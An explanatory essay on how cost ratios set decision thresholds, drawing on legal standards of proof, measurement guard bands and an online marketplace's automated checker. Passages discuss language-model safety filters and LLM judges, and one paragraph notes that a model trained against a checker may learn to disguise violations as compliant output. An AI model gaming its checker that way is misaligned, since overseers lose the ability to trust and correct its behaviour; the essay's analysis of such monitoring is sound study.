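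Laudan and Saunders also noticed that the ratio between the two errors has no fixed meaning once all four utilities count. Subtracting 10 from each of Lillquist's numbers changes the errors from −1 and −10 to −11 and −20, so their ratio falls from 10:1 to less than 2:1. The threshold stays at 83% because it depends only on the differences between utilities.

A designer can keep the short formula by measuring each cost as a difference. The cost of a false flag is how much worse the outcome is than if the checker had passed the same compliant item. The cost of a false pass is how much worse the outcome is than if the checker had flagged the same violation. The two formulas are then identical.

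This definition can change what the marketplace should do. Suppose a forbidden health claim does as much harm as a wrongful removal, which suggests a threshold of 0.5. If most of the likely buyers have already read the claim, removing the listing might prevent only a fifth of that harm. The cost of a false pass is then 0.2 instead of 1, so the threshold rises to 1 / 1.2, or 0.83, and the tea listing stays up.

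### Where the costs come from

One way to find the costs is to ask people. In 2011 Nicholas Scurich and Richard John asked former psychiatric patients and psychiatrists about physical restraints in hospitals. Jellema reports that the median patient thought one unnecessary use of restraints was as bad as 141 failures to use them when needed. The median psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses. By Kaplan's formula, the patients' answer gives a threshold of 99.3% and the psychiatrists' answer gives 12.5%. In two other studies, which compared a stay in a psychiatric hospital with a knife attack, the answers varied so much that an average would probably have misled readers.

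Jellema concludes that society has no consensus for researchers to discover. Laudan and Saunders, in *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof* (2009), also found that legal scholars disagree over both the utilities and the equations, although they hoped to build a shared view. They suggested asking judges or jurors how much they would pay to turn a false acquittal into a correct conviction, or a false conviction into a correct acquittal. This question at least measures the right differences. But a marketplace would probably get a much higher threshold by asking its sellers than by asking its buyers, so the result would largely depend on whom it asked.

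A rough estimate of the cost ratio may be enough for most items. If the best guess is 10 but the true value could be three times higher or lower, the threshold lies between 0.77 and 0.97. If the best guess is 1, the same uncertainty gives a range from 0.25 to 0.75. The marketplace can decide on every item outside the range without a more precise ratio. It can therefore decide on the tea listing, at 0.8, if the best guess is 1, but not if it is 10.

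When the marketplace must use a single threshold, it should average the possible costs rather than the thresholds they imply. Suppose a false pass costs 1 unit, and a false flag is equally likely to cost 1 unit, because the seller relists the next day, or 19, because the business fails. These costs give thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95, which average 0.725. But the average cost of a false flag is 10, which gives a threshold of 0.91. With a threshold of 0.725, the marketplace would remove the tea listing, even though removing it has a higher expected cost than leaving it up.

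### Harms to different people

A false flag harms the seller, while a false pass may harm a buyer who stops taking prescribed medicine. The formula puts the two harms on one scale. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, a set of notes for a 2012 philosophy course, points out that Kaplan's "utility" can include more than happiness or money. A person can use the formula without being a utilitarian, but must still assign numbers and compare harms to different people.

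Nobody can avoid that comparison, because any threshold favors one group over the other. The formula makes the choice explicit, but it does not determine whose harms to include. A company that counted only its own costs, such as refunds, complaints and fines, could calculate a threshold correctly and still treat both sellers and buyers badly. The total also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. If the checker often misreads listings in a regional dialect, the same few sellers may receive most of the false flags, even when the average harm is low.

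### Whether punishing the innocent is a cost or a wrong

Laudan argued for a much lower criminal standard because of the harm that mistaken acquittals cause. According to Ross, Laudan reasoned that an ordinary person in the United States is far more likely to become the victim of a violent reoffender than to be wrongfully convicted. At one point Laudan suggested a threshold of about 65%, which implies that a false conviction is less than twice as bad as a false acquittal.

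Critics have attacked Laudan's crime statistics, but Ross thinks the argument would be troubling even if the statistics were right. If reoffending became even worse, the same reasoning could justify imprisoning people on reasonable suspicion. Ross objects that this would sacrifice the accused for the benefit of everyone else. He would let the expected benefits of punishment influence what happens after a conviction, but not how much proof a conviction needs.

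Another reply is that the state itself inflicts a wrongful punishment, whereas it only fails to prevent a reoffender's next crime. Laudan answered that the state also acts when it sets up a system that releases people despite fairly strong evidence. Ross doubts that the distinction between inflicting harm and failing to prevent it can settle the dispute. A marketplace would find this distinction even harder to rely on, because the marketplace displays the forbidden claims and may earn a fee from each sale.

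The MIT notes raise a more basic problem. The calculation could favor convicting someone known to be innocent if the conviction did more good than harm, for example by calming a dangerous crowd. The cost of a false conviction would then be negative, and conviction would have the lower expected cost even at p = 0. Avoiding this result requires a rule that the costs cannot override. A checker's rule might be never to record a violation against a seller whose listing probably complied, whatever the benefit to buyers.

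### Acting before any harm is done

A rule like that would still let the marketplace block the charger at 0.15, provided it did not record a violation. No trial standard for a final finding of liability is that low, but legal systems do act on probabilities below those standards when they investigate or take precautions. Ross suggests that a government facing a deadly, contagious disease might justifiably quarantine people who have only a 50% chance of being infected. Quarantine, unlike a criminal conviction, does not blame them for anything.

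In *Criminal Proof*, Ross (2023) calls such precautions hedging. An employer hedges, for example, by refusing a job to someone acquitted of sexual abuse whose record shows a serious allegation. Ross considers the ethics of hedging debatable and says that criminal courts should not endorse it. The marketplace should likewise tell the charger's seller that it is taking a precaution rather than recording a violation, because if it recorded a violation for every charger with a score of 0.15, 85% of those records would be false.

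The closest legal parallel to blocking an action in advance is a court order that restrains someone to prevent a future crime. Jellema imagines a law under which a court can send a repeat violent offender to a treatment facility for up to two years if serious harm to others is "likely". He takes "likely" to mean about 50% and looks for utilities that would justify that threshold. The table shows the ones he tried first and the ones he settled on.

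| Outcome | First attempt | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a harmless person | 0 | 0 |
| Detaining a dangerous person | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| Detaining a harmless person | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Releasing a dangerous person | −1 | −1 |
| Resulting threshold | about 10% | about 52% |

Jellema rejected a 10% threshold as far too low and traced the mistake to his assumption that releasing a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one. He had taken that ratio from a 1977 article by John Monahan, who was comparing a killing with three days of confinement. The imagined law allows two years of confinement, and most violence is not murder, so Jellema revised the ratio to make detaining a harmless person almost as bad as releasing a dangerous one.

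This method of adjusting principles and judgments until they agree is called reflective equilibrium. A skeptic could object that Jellema changed the costs until they produced the 50% he started with, and that his argument gives no reason to choose −0.7 over, say, −0.5. Still, the first result did expose an error. A marketplace could make the same error by estimating the harm of a one-hour delay and then using the resulting threshold to decide when to close accounts.

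Jellema's example also shows why the utility assigned to correct verdicts matters. Some writers set it to zero because, they argue, nobody should regret a correct decision. That is plausible for punishment, if the guilty deserve it, but a person in preventive detention loses two years without having yet committed the crime in question. Setting that loss to zero would lower Jellema's revised threshold from 52% to 41%.

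After a checker blocks a payment or a message, a reviewer can examine it and work out whether it would have broken the rule. A court that detains someone lacks this advantage, since it has to predict what he will choose to do and cannot find out afterwards whether it was right.

Some American laws on psychiatric commitment combine two standards by requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt that a person is likely to do serious harm. Fredrick Vars interpreted this as 90% confidence that the risk is at least 50%. He calculated that an existing risk-assessment tool would have to predict a risk of 65% or more to meet this standard. Christopher Slobogin called such combined standards a possible "sleight of hand", because they sound demanding while the risk may be modest.

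A designer could add a similar margin when a checker's scores are unreliable. But the true probability may be higher or lower than the score, so the margin protects sellers by reducing the protection for buyers. If the cost ratio already gives extra weight to sellers, the margin favors them a second time.

### One standard or many

If costs determine the threshold, it should change whenever the cost ratio does. Kaplan accepted this, and the MIT notes quote him as saying that the necessary probability will vary with the crime "and indeed with the particular defendant". The notes also describe him as inconsistent about what jurors should know. He wanted to tell them about mandatory minimum sentences because these affect the costs of error, but he approved of hiding a defendant's criminal record, which also affects those costs.

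Lillquist defended a flexible criminal standard and saw the vagueness of "reasonable doubt" as an advantage, because jurors can adapt it to the case. He thought the choice between a fixed and a flexible standard depends on how much the ideal threshold varies between cases and how badly jurors would misjudge it. He expected the ideal threshold to vary widely, since crimes range from making burglary tools to murder, and penalties from a fine to life in prison. He admitted that nobody knows how often jurors would misjudge the threshold, but he was reassured that people in the legal system have long been content with a vague standard. That is weak evidence, because people rarely learn which verdicts were mistaken.

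Ross agrees that the harms of the two errors give little support to a single criminal standard. One standard would be right for every crime only if those harms always rose and fell together, which would be a remarkable coincidence. But he rejects the conclusion that the harms should always determine the standard. Mistakenly releasing a murderer can be so dangerous that the formula might require less proof for murder than for petty theft. Laudan (2018), however, proposed a lower standard for serial offenders in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, because wrongly acquitting them does more harm.

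Ross instead proposes a minimum level of proof for every crime, high enough for a reasonable observer to believe that the defendant is guilty. Harsher punishments raise the requirement above that minimum, but the danger of releasing a guilty person never lowers it. He argues that learning how dangerous a suspect would be, if guilty, is a reason to recheck the evidence and perhaps take precautions, but doesn't make weak evidence sufficient for blame.

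Some historical evidence suggests that juries already behave this way. Ross cites a study by Anna Bindler and Randi Hjalmarsson of more than 200,000 old criminal cases, which found that convictions for the same crimes rose after the death penalty and transportation to penal colonies were abolished. Jurors may have wanted less proof once the penalties were milder. Ross acknowledges that they may instead have been acquitting people they thought guilty earlier, to spare them a cruel punishment. *Two meanings of 'reasonableness'* (Picinali, 2013) argues from the meaning of "reasonable" that reasonable doubt cannot move with the stakes at all.

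Much of the case for a fixed standard is that jurors who choose their own thresholds may treat similar defendants differently, or demand less proof against members of a group they dislike. Shari Diamond and Elisabeth Stoffelmayr suggested limiting this freedom by giving jurors a narrow range to choose from, such as 87% to 92%, or by writing separate standards for more specific classes of case. An automated checker can apply hundreds of thresholds consistently, so a marketplace can vary p* by rule and by consequence while keeping it the same for everyone in a given class.

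Ross's disagreement with Laudan still matters when the marketplace defines those classes. Suppose it sets a lower threshold for sellers with earlier violations because they are more likely to repeat a forbidden claim after a false pass. If the checker also uses their record as evidence about the new listing, the record may already have raised p. Such a seller would then face both a higher score and a lower threshold for the same sentence about herbal tea. Kaplan's formula permits this if the record affects both the probability of a violation and the harm from a false pass. On Ross's view, the marketplace could delay or inspect the listing because of the record, but could not accept weaker proof that the seller broke the rule.

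## Why a threshold does not fix the balance of errors

A marketplace that treats a false flag as ten times as harmful as a false pass should flag a listing when the probability of a violation is above about 0.91. At that threshold, even a checker with perfectly calibrated probabilities could pass 450 violations for every honest listing it flags, or less than one, so the ratio of errors need not be ten to one.

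### Blackstone's ratio as a count of errors

Blackstone's ten to one is not the only ratio that has been proposed. Pi and colleagues recount that John Fortescue would rather have let twenty guilty people escape than have one innocent person punished, and that Matthew Hale put the number at five. In *Fatico*, Judge Weinstein converted such ratios directly into percentages. He wrote that a 95% standard means we would rather free twenty guilty people than convict more than one innocent person, that a 99% standard raises the twenty to a hundred, and that Blackstone's ten corresponds to somewhat more than 90%.

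DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that this conversion fails if the ten and the one count actual errors. A 91% threshold can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, including one with more wrongful convictions. The ratio depends on how well juries tell guilty defendants from innocent ones and on the share of defendants who are guilty.

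Two rules with the same threshold of 0.91 can produce different balances of errors. Suppose the marketplace checks 1,000 listings against its rule that sellers may not claim to cure a disease. The evidence is usually clear, so 600 listings score 0.95 and 400 score 0.05. The checker flags the 600, of which 30 (5%) complied. It passes the 400, of which 20 (5%) broke the rule.

The checker then tests 1,000 listings against the rule that no listing may mislead. Only 100 score 0.99, and the other 900 score 0.5. It flags the 100, including one that complied, and passes the 900, including 450 that broke the rule.

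| | Cure rule | Misleading-listing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio | about 10 | about 10 |
| Threshold | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| False flags | 30 | 1 |
| False passes | 20 | 450 |
| Error ratio (false passes per false flag) | 0.67 | 450 |
| Share of compliant listings flagged | 7.3% | 0.2% |
| Share of violations passed | 3.4% | 82% |
| Share of all verdicts that are wrong | 5% | 45% |

The first two rows depend only on the costs, while the others also depend on the listings and the checker. Here the base rates are close, at 59% and 55%, so most of the difference comes from how well the checker separates violations from compliant listings. The mix of listings also affects the error ratio. If only 100 listings had scored 0.95 on the cure rule and 900 had scored 0.05, there would have been 5 false flags and 45 false passes, a ratio of 9.

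DeKay concludes that the mistake is aiming for a particular error ratio, not using a threshold. The example supports him. To reach ten false passes for each false flag under the misleading-listing rule, the marketplace would have to remove 80 of the listings that score 0.5, which are as likely to comply as to violate the rule. This would leave it with 41 false flags and 410 false passes. If a false pass does 1 unit of harm and a false flag does 10, total harm would rise from 460 to 820. To reach the same ratio under the cure rule, the marketplace would have to leave up about 193 listings that are each 95% likely to be violations, and total harm would rise from 320 to about 407.

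Some readers, including Laurence Tribe, thought Justice Harlan's concurrence in *Winship* meant that the criminal standard should produce many more wrongful acquittals than wrongful convictions. DeKay thinks they misread Harlan, who compared the harms of the two errors but set no target for how often each should occur. According to DeKay, the Supreme Court has discussed both the ratio of harms and the ratio of error counts but has never equated them. In *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), the Court called a ten-to-one weighting of the two harms "perhaps not an unreasonable assumption", without mentioning that the researchers who used it had taken it from Blackstone.

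Pi and colleagues prefer to read Blackstone's maxim as a ratio of harms, which does yield the 91% threshold, rather than as a desired ratio of error counts. They argue that researchers can investigate harms, whereas a desired count "smacks of arbitrariness". DeKay doubts that the people who recited these ratios had harms in mind. A designer doesn't need to settle that question, as long as whoever supplies the "ten" says whether it is a ratio of harms or of error counts.

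The ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions is easy to confuse with the ratio of guilty to innocent people punished. Erik Lillquist invented a pool of 100 defendants in which a 90% standard led to 68 wrongful acquittals and one wrongful conviction. His jurors were badly calibrated: of seven defendants they thought 5% likely to be guilty, four were guilty. He suggested that plea bargaining might cause such a gap by removing guilty defendants before trial. Pi and colleagues find so large an effect implausible and argue that it would not matter anyway. They imagine 100 suspects, of whom 91 are guilty and take a plea deal, while nine are innocent, go to trial and lose. They call this a ten-to-one distribution of errors, but they are comparing guilty people punished with innocent people punished. No guilty suspect escapes, so there are nine wrongful convictions and no wrongful acquittals.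 A threshold does limit the proportion of punished people who are innocent. Similarly, if scores are calibrated and only items scoring at least 0.91 are flagged, at most 9% of flagged items are flagged wrongly.

### Capping one kind of error

A designer can control one error rate directly by first deciding what share of compliant items the checker may flag, say 5%, and then catching as many violations as that limit allows. To do this, the designer scores a sample of items known to comply and sets the threshold so that no more than 5% of them reach it. This approach comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, and *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) applies a test from their 1933 work to law.

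A cap on the share of compliant listings wrongly flagged protects people who follow the rule. With a 5% cap, a compliant listing has at most a 5% chance of being taken down, however many others break the rule. The designer doesn't need to know the base rate or decide how much harm a false pass does. For a given rule, capping an error rate and minimizing the total harm from errors both flag the items with the strongest evidence first, but they set different cutoffs.

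Under the cure rule, 410 listings complied, so a 5% cap allows 20 false flags. The marketplace could remove only 400 of the 600 listings that score 0.95. Under the misleading-listing rule, 451 listings complied, so the cap allows 22 false flags. The listings at 0.99 account for one of them, so the marketplace could also remove 42 listings that score 0.5. Using the same cap for both rules therefore means treating a false flag as at least 19 times as harmful as a false pass under the cure rule, but as no more harmful under the misleading-listing rule. That is hard to defend if the marketplace knows how harmful each error is. A cap makes more sense when people can't agree on the harms, or when compliant users have a right not to face more than a certain risk of a false flag.

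A cap that holds on the designer's sample may not hold on new items. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested a filter that screens prompts before they reach a small language model. The filter, Jev, is a model that answers a developer's question with a probability, and here the question was whether a prompt is harmful. The test used 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, with the safe prompts drawn from a benchmark of questions that sound dangerous, such as "What is suicide?" With a threshold of 0.5, the filter reduced the share of harmful prompts that received an answer from 73.2% to 2.4%, but it raised the share of safe prompts refused from 1.2% to 10.8%.

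Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a two-stage design, which let doubtful prompts through and then checked the model's reply. It refused only 4.0% of the safe prompts but answered 5.6% of the harmful ones. To compare the designs fairly, they raised the simple filter's threshold to 0.765, where it also refused 4.0% of the safe prompts. The simple filter then answered only 4.6% of the harmful ones. After they retuned the two-stage design as well, it did slightly better, answering 3.9% of the harmful prompts.

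Finally, they chose a threshold using 60% of the prompts, with a 10% cap on refusals of safe prompts, and tested it on the remaining 40%. The filter refused 14.0% of the new safe prompts and answered 2.8% of the new harmful ones. The test set had only about 100 safe prompts, so the filter refused about 14 when the cap allowed 10. A filter with a true refusal rate of 10% would refuse 14 or more about one time in eight.

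Chance alone could therefore explain the miss, but a miss in this direction is to be expected, because a designer who picks the lowest threshold that meets the cap on a sample will tend to pick one that performs better on that sample than elsewhere. The choice was also unstable. The best threshold under the 10% cap was 0.51 on all the prompts but 0.44 on the 60% used for tuning. A marketplace that promises its sellers a 10% cap should aim lower than that on its own sample, or use one of the methods that give statistical guarantees, some of which let the judge abstain. It should also draw the sample from its ordinary listings. The safe prompts in this study were unusually hard, so neither 10% nor 14% is a good estimate of how often the filter would refuse ordinary users.

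### What an observed error ratio leaves out

Error ratios are also easy to misread when researchers measure them afterwards. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense for language models that accept spoken requests, and uses a language-model judge to decide whether the models' replies are unsafe. To test the judge, the researchers had people label 500 replies without seeing its verdicts. The judge flagged 43 replies that people considered safe and passed 3 that people considered unsafe. The paper describes this as a conservative skew of about 14 to 1.

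All 43 false flags were on replies that began with a clear refusal, then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested a legitimate alternative. The judge apparently flagged them because of their topic. The skew therefore doesn't show that the judge has a low threshold, or that anyone designed it to treat a false pass as 14 times as harmful as a false flag. A higher threshold might remove some of the false flags, but it could also let through real violations. Teaching the judge to recognize this kind of refusal would address the cause.

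The ratio also depends on the share of unsafe replies in the sample. People labeled 314 of the replies safe and 186 unsafe, so the judge wrongly flagged 13.7% of the safe replies and wrongly passed 1.6% of the unsafe ones. Lin and colleagues give the second figure as 3 in 500, which makes the judge look better because the 500 includes safe replies, which it could not have wrongly passed. Suppose the judge kept the same two error rates on 10,000 new replies. If 1% of them were unsafe, it would make about 1,356 false flags and 2 false passes. If 90% were unsafe, it would make about 137 false flags and 145 false passes, so its errors would no longer be mostly false flags.

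Lin and colleagues argue that the judge overestimates risk, so its figures for successful attacks are upper limits. With these error rates, that is true only while fewer than about nine in ten replies are unsafe. The nine-in-ten figure is uncertain because the estimate for false passes is based on three cases.

### When the checker changes behavior

Sellers change their listings in response to the checker's verdicts, which the analysis so far has left out. When they notice which listings disappear, some stop making forbidden claims, and others delete harmless customer stories to be safe. Kaplow calls the first effect deterrence and the second chilling, and argues that the best threshold depends on both.

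He measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, LR, which compares how often violations and compliant items produce the same evidence:

LR = P(evidence | violation) / P(evidence | compliance).

If sellers who break the rule write lines like "my arthritis was gone" eight times as often as sellers who comply, such a line has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 8. The odds of a violation are the LR multiplied by the odds before seeing the evidence, which come from the base rate. For the tea listing to have odds of 4, the evidence needs an LR of 4 if half of all listings break the rule, but 396 if only 1% do.

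The cost formula can be written in the same terms. With a cost ratio of R, the checker flags when

LR > R × (share of compliant items / share of violations).

To derive a rule for deterrence, Kaplow asks what happens if a court lowers its evidence threshold slightly. People who commit harmful acts now face a greater risk of a penalty, and that risk grows in proportion to how often harmful acts produce evidence of the newly sufficient strength. Some of them stop, and each act they give up brings society a gain. Harmless acts sometimes produce the same evidence, so some people give those up too, each at a loss. The court should keep lowering the threshold until the extra loss equals the extra gain. It should therefore impose a penalty when

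LR > (Chilled × Loss) / (Deterred × Gain).

"Chilled" and "Deterred" are the numbers of harmless and harmful acts people would give up in response to the same increase in risk. Suppose such an increase would prevent 30 harmless customer stories and 10 forbidden claims on the marketplace, and losing a harmless story does twice as much harm as preventing a forbidden claim does good. The critical LR is then (30 × 2) / (10 × 1), or 6. The tea listing has a 0.8 probability of violation both where half of all listings break the rule and where only 1% do, but its LR is 4 in the first case and 396 in the second. It should therefore stay up in the first case and come down in the second.

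This rule does not include the base rate, which can still matter indirectly because a marketplace with many honest sellers has more of them to frighten off.

Kaplow points out that a stricter standard may even increase the number of mistakes against innocent people, because people can change their behavior in response. Suppose the marketplace raises its threshold and the chance of falsely flagging a harmless story falls from 2% to 1.5%. If sellers respond by posting 15,000 harmless stories instead of 10,000, false flags rise from 200 to 225. The same can happen when the authorities investigate only after harm has occurred. A higher standard deters fewer crimes, more crimes lead to more investigations, and each investigation may end in a mistake against an innocent person.

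Targets based on counts of correct and incorrect findings also give odd results. In a system that deters every violation and rarely makes a mistake, the ratio of correct to mistaken findings of liability is zero, because nobody has broken the rule. If everyone breaks the rule and penalties are random, the ratio is infinite. If a marketplace judged its checker by the share of removals that were correct, the checker's score could therefore fall as sellers became more honest.

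### How far the argument reaches

Kaplow's basic model assumes that people know the risk of a penalty and act only when their private benefit exceeds the expected penalty. It also assumes that the authorities examine a fixed share of acts, that penalties are monetary, and that nobody settles, and it leaves out the cost of running the system. Kaplow later relaxes several of these assumptions. Adding a conscience or a fear of disgrace would change little, since either can count as a reduction in the private benefit. The hardest problem is finding the quantities to put into the model. Kaplow admits that the necessary evidence is not readily available, but replies that applying the ordinary standards properly takes almost as much information.

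A more serious objection is that the threshold can penalize sellers who probably committed no violation. With a critical LR of 6 and a base rate of 1%, the marketplace would remove listings whose probability of violation is as low as 6%. Kaplow accepts that most people want courts to reach the most likely truth in each case, but he would not treat this objection as decisive because he regards accuracy as a means to social welfare. Ross requires evidence that justifies blaming the individual, which rules out such removals, at least where a removal counts as a finding against the seller.

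The economic paper *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* gives some weight to avoiding error for its own sake. In its model, rules like those of the common law are best when incentives matter most, even though they may not minimize expected error. As avoiding error matters more, rules like those of civil-law countries, which set a higher standard of proof, become best. This result is more favorable to the preponderance standard than Kaplow's analysis is. He reports that economic models usually leave out chilling and that including it changes the results radically. In his own version without chilling, the rule is to impose a penalty when the LR exceeds 1.

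The argument matters most when the same people encounter a checker repeatedly and can choose what to do, as professional sellers and advertisers can. It matters less for someone who sells one old bicycle or a seller who breaks a rule without realizing it. If most violations are accidents, removals deter little, and under Kaplow's rule the checker should require strong evidence. Pi and colleagues add that would-be offenders probably think in broad categories of offense, so adjusting the standard to the details of each case would have little effect on them. This is another reason to fix one threshold for a whole class in advance.

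Kaplow takes a different approach to decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a drug or a power plant. These decisions prevent harm directly, so the base rate matters again and the ordinary cost formula applies. Blocking a charger that may catch fire and filtering prompts to a finished language model are both decisions of this kind. The model will not change its answers in response to the filter, although its users may rephrase their requests. Many real decisions are mixed. For example, the prospect of a drug being refused also affects which drugs companies try to develop.

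A language model that developers train against a checker adapts more directly than a seller does, because each penalty changes how the model behaves. False flags during training can make it avoid harmless answers, which is a form of chilling, and false passes leave violations uncorrected. But in his derivation, Kaplow assumes that each kind of act produces each kind of evidence at a fixed rate. A model in training may learn to produce violations that look compliant, just as a seller may replace "my arthritis was gone" with a hint that buyers will understand. Lowering the threshold could then lead to better-disguised violations rather than fewer, and the old likelihood ratios would be wrong.

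A marketplace can test for these effects by changing the threshold in some product categories but not others. People would have to label a random sample of new listings in each category, including listings the checker passed, because the checker would miss any violations that sellers had learned to disguise.

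## Laws and technical standards that turn proof into a number

American appeals courts have mostly refused to put a number on reasonable doubt, but European food law contains one. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/765* (2026), which applies from 1 January 2027, a batch of food breaks a pesticide limit only if the laboratory's result exceeds the limit "beyond reasonable doubt", which the regulation defines with a subtraction. Inspectors have used the same phrase for lead, cadmium and other contaminants since *Commission Regulation (EC) No 333/2007* (2007).

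### Pesticide limits

Call the laboratory's result x and the allowance for measurement error U. The batch fails when

x − U > limit.

For enforcement, laboratories must use a default U of 50% of the result, so a batch fails only if the reading is more than twice the limit. In the regulation's example, the limit is 1 and the reading is 2.2. Subtracting a U of 1.1 leaves 1.1, which is above the limit, so the batch fails. For copper, the default U is 20%, so a batch fails if the reading is more than 1.25 times the limit.

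Suppose an inspector tests the herbal tea from the earlier marketplace example for a pesticide with a limit of 1 mg/kg, and the laboratory reports 1.8 mg/kg. Subtracting 0.9 leaves 0.9, so the batch officially complies, even though the best estimate is 80% over the limit.

The burden of proof makes a large difference here. If the seller had to prove compliance with the same margin, the test would be x + U ≤ limit. One and a half times the reading would have to be within the limit, so the reading could be at most two thirds of the limit. Any reading between 0.67 and 2 mg/kg passes under the actual rule but would fail under the reversed one.

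We can turn this rule into a probability because U is based on the standard deviation of the measurement error, which measurement scientists call the standard uncertainty, u. They multiply u by a coverage factor, here 2, to get U, so a default U of 50% means a standard uncertainty of 25% of the reading. If errors follow a normal distribution, the true value has about a 95.5% chance of lying within U of the reading, which the regulation rounds to 95%. The other 4.5% is split equally between values above and below that range. When x − U exactly equals the limit, the seller complies only if the true value is below the range, which has a probability of 2.3%. The probability of a violation is therefore 97.7%.

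Here p* is about 0.977, which implies a cost ratio of about 43, compared with about 9 for American judges' average of 90.1% for reasonable doubt. The tea at 1.8 mg/kg passes at the 0.977 threshold even though it has a 96% probability of exceeding the limit, which would be enough to fail it by most judges' standard.

The 97.7% figure accounts only for measurement uncertainty, and it assumes the default value. The Commission calculated that default from years of tests comparing European laboratories, and each laboratory must show that its own uncertainty is no larger. When a more precise laboratory fails a batch, the probability of a violation is higher than 97.7%. If its U were 30%, for example, a reading of twice the limit would put the probability above 99.9%. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the inspector took an unusually contaminated sample. The regulation removes this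 doubt by definition, because it applies the limit to the sample and treats the result as representative of the whole batch. Detailed sampling rules reduce the problem, and the laboratory must confirm which pesticide it found and measure it a second time before reporting a violation.

The one exception is when the level in a sample would take consumers over the pesticide's acute reference dose, roughly the amount a person can safely eat in a day. The authority may then use a smaller margin as a precaution. It can use the laboratory's own uncertainty instead of the default, a lower coverage factor, or both. A laboratory with a U of 30% could fail the tea at 1.43 mg/kg and still be 97.7% sure of a violation, because its measurements are more precise than the default assumes. Lowering the coverage factor from 2 to 1, however, lowers the standard of proof. With the default uncertainty, the tea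 would then fail at 1.33 mg/kg, where the probability of a violation is 84%. That threshold treats a wrongful failure as about five times as bad as a missed violation.

This follows Kaplan's reasoning, since a false pass does more harm when the food could make someone ill that day. But the regulation doesn't require the authority to lower the coverage factor, or say how far it may lower it. Two countries could treat the same reading differently, which is the kind of case-by-case choice that Justice Blackmun rejected in *Santosky*.

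### Guard bands

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) also known as JCGM 106, sets out the general theory behind such rules. It distinguishes the legal limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the reading. The gap between them is called a guard band.

The guide calls the probability that an item meets its requirement the conformance probability. The probability of a violation, p, is 1 minus that. For an upper limit T, a reading y and normally distributed errors,

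p = Φ((y − T) / u),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. For the tea, y − T is 0.8 and u is 0.45, so z is 1.78 and p is 0.96.

A rule with no guard band is called simple acceptance, or shared risk, a term that resembles Chief Justice Burger's description of the preponderance standard. An item passes if its reading is within the limit, and when the reading is exactly at the limit, either verdict has a 50% chance of being wrong. Guarded rejection, which the pesticide rule uses, puts the acceptance limit beyond the legal one so that an inspector has clear evidence before acting against anyone. Guarded acceptance puts the acceptance limit inside the legal one to protect whoever will rely on the item.

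The table applies all three to a pesticide limit of 1 mg/kg, with the default uncertainty and a guard band of width U.

| Decision rule | Highest reading that passes | Threshold (p*) | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded rejection | 2 mg/kg | 0.977 | 43:1 |
| Simple acceptance | 1 mg/kg | 0.50 | 1:1 |
| Guarded acceptance | 0.67 mg/kg | 0.023 | 1:43 |

*Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), written by the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, for the laboratories it oversees, gives a simple example of guarded acceptance. A customer needs thread that holds a load of 10 newtons and asks the laboratory to ignore measurement uncertainty, which accredited laboratories may not do. The laboratory can measure the load to within 0.1 newtons, so it proposes to test the thread at 10.1 newtons. A thread that survives has a 97.7% chance of having held the full 10 newtons.

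OIML's best-known example of guarded rejection is a speeding ticket. The limit is 100 km/h, and the police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% of the reading. The police want to be at least 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. In a normal distribution, 99.9% corresponds to 3.09 standard deviations, so the reading v must satisfy

v − 3.09 × 0.02v ≥ 100.

This gives v ≥ 100 / 0.938, or about 107 km/h. A driver measured at 105 km/h gets no ticket, even though they are 99% likely to have been speeding. The pesticide rule's 97.7% would put the cutoff at about 104 km/h.

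A threshold of 99.9% implies that a wrongful ticket is 999 times as bad as letting a speeder go, which few people would say if asked. The threshold is practical for the police because their radar is accurate. Raising it from 97.7% to 99.9% spares only drivers measured between 104 and 107 km/h. If the radar had the 25% uncertainty of the pesticide tests, 99.9% confidence would require a reading of about 440 km/h.

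OIML uses a lower standard where the consequence is milder. Laboratories screen farm animals for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter. Some animals also produce it naturally, so regulators tolerate up to 2.00 µg/L. A sample is suspect if the laboratory is at least 95% sure that it exceeds this level, and the only consequence is a confirmation test. The laboratory in the example estimated its standard deviation, 0.20 µg/L, from ten measurements. That is too few for a reliable estimate, so the guide widens the guard band from 0.33 to 0.37 µg/L. A designer who estimates a checker's error from a few dozen labeled items has the same problem and should also widen the margin.

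### What was known before the measurement

The speeding calculation uses only the radar reading. OIML's guide starts from Bayes' theorem, which combines new evidence with a base rate as in the previous section, but it simplifies the formulas for cases where little was known beforehand. Traffic police may know more, such as the usual speeds on a road. Suppose those speeds average 90 km/h with a standard deviation of 5, so that about 2% of drivers exceed 100. The most likely true speed for a reading of 107 is then about 104, because some high readings come from slower cars measured with an upward error. The probability that the driver was speeding falls from 99.9% to 98.7%, so wrongful tickets at that reading would be 13 times as common as the police intended.

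An effect of this size hardly matters for the driver at 107, but it would matter much more with weaker evidence. Pesticide tests have a far larger uncertainty. If illegal residues are rare, a reading just over twice the limit is less than 97.7% likely to be a real violation.

### Risk for one item and risk for all of them

OIML distinguishes specific risk from global risk, which people often confuse. Specific risk is the probability that the verdict on one item is wrong, given its reading. Global risk is the probability, before measurement, that a randomly chosen item will get a wrong verdict of a given kind.

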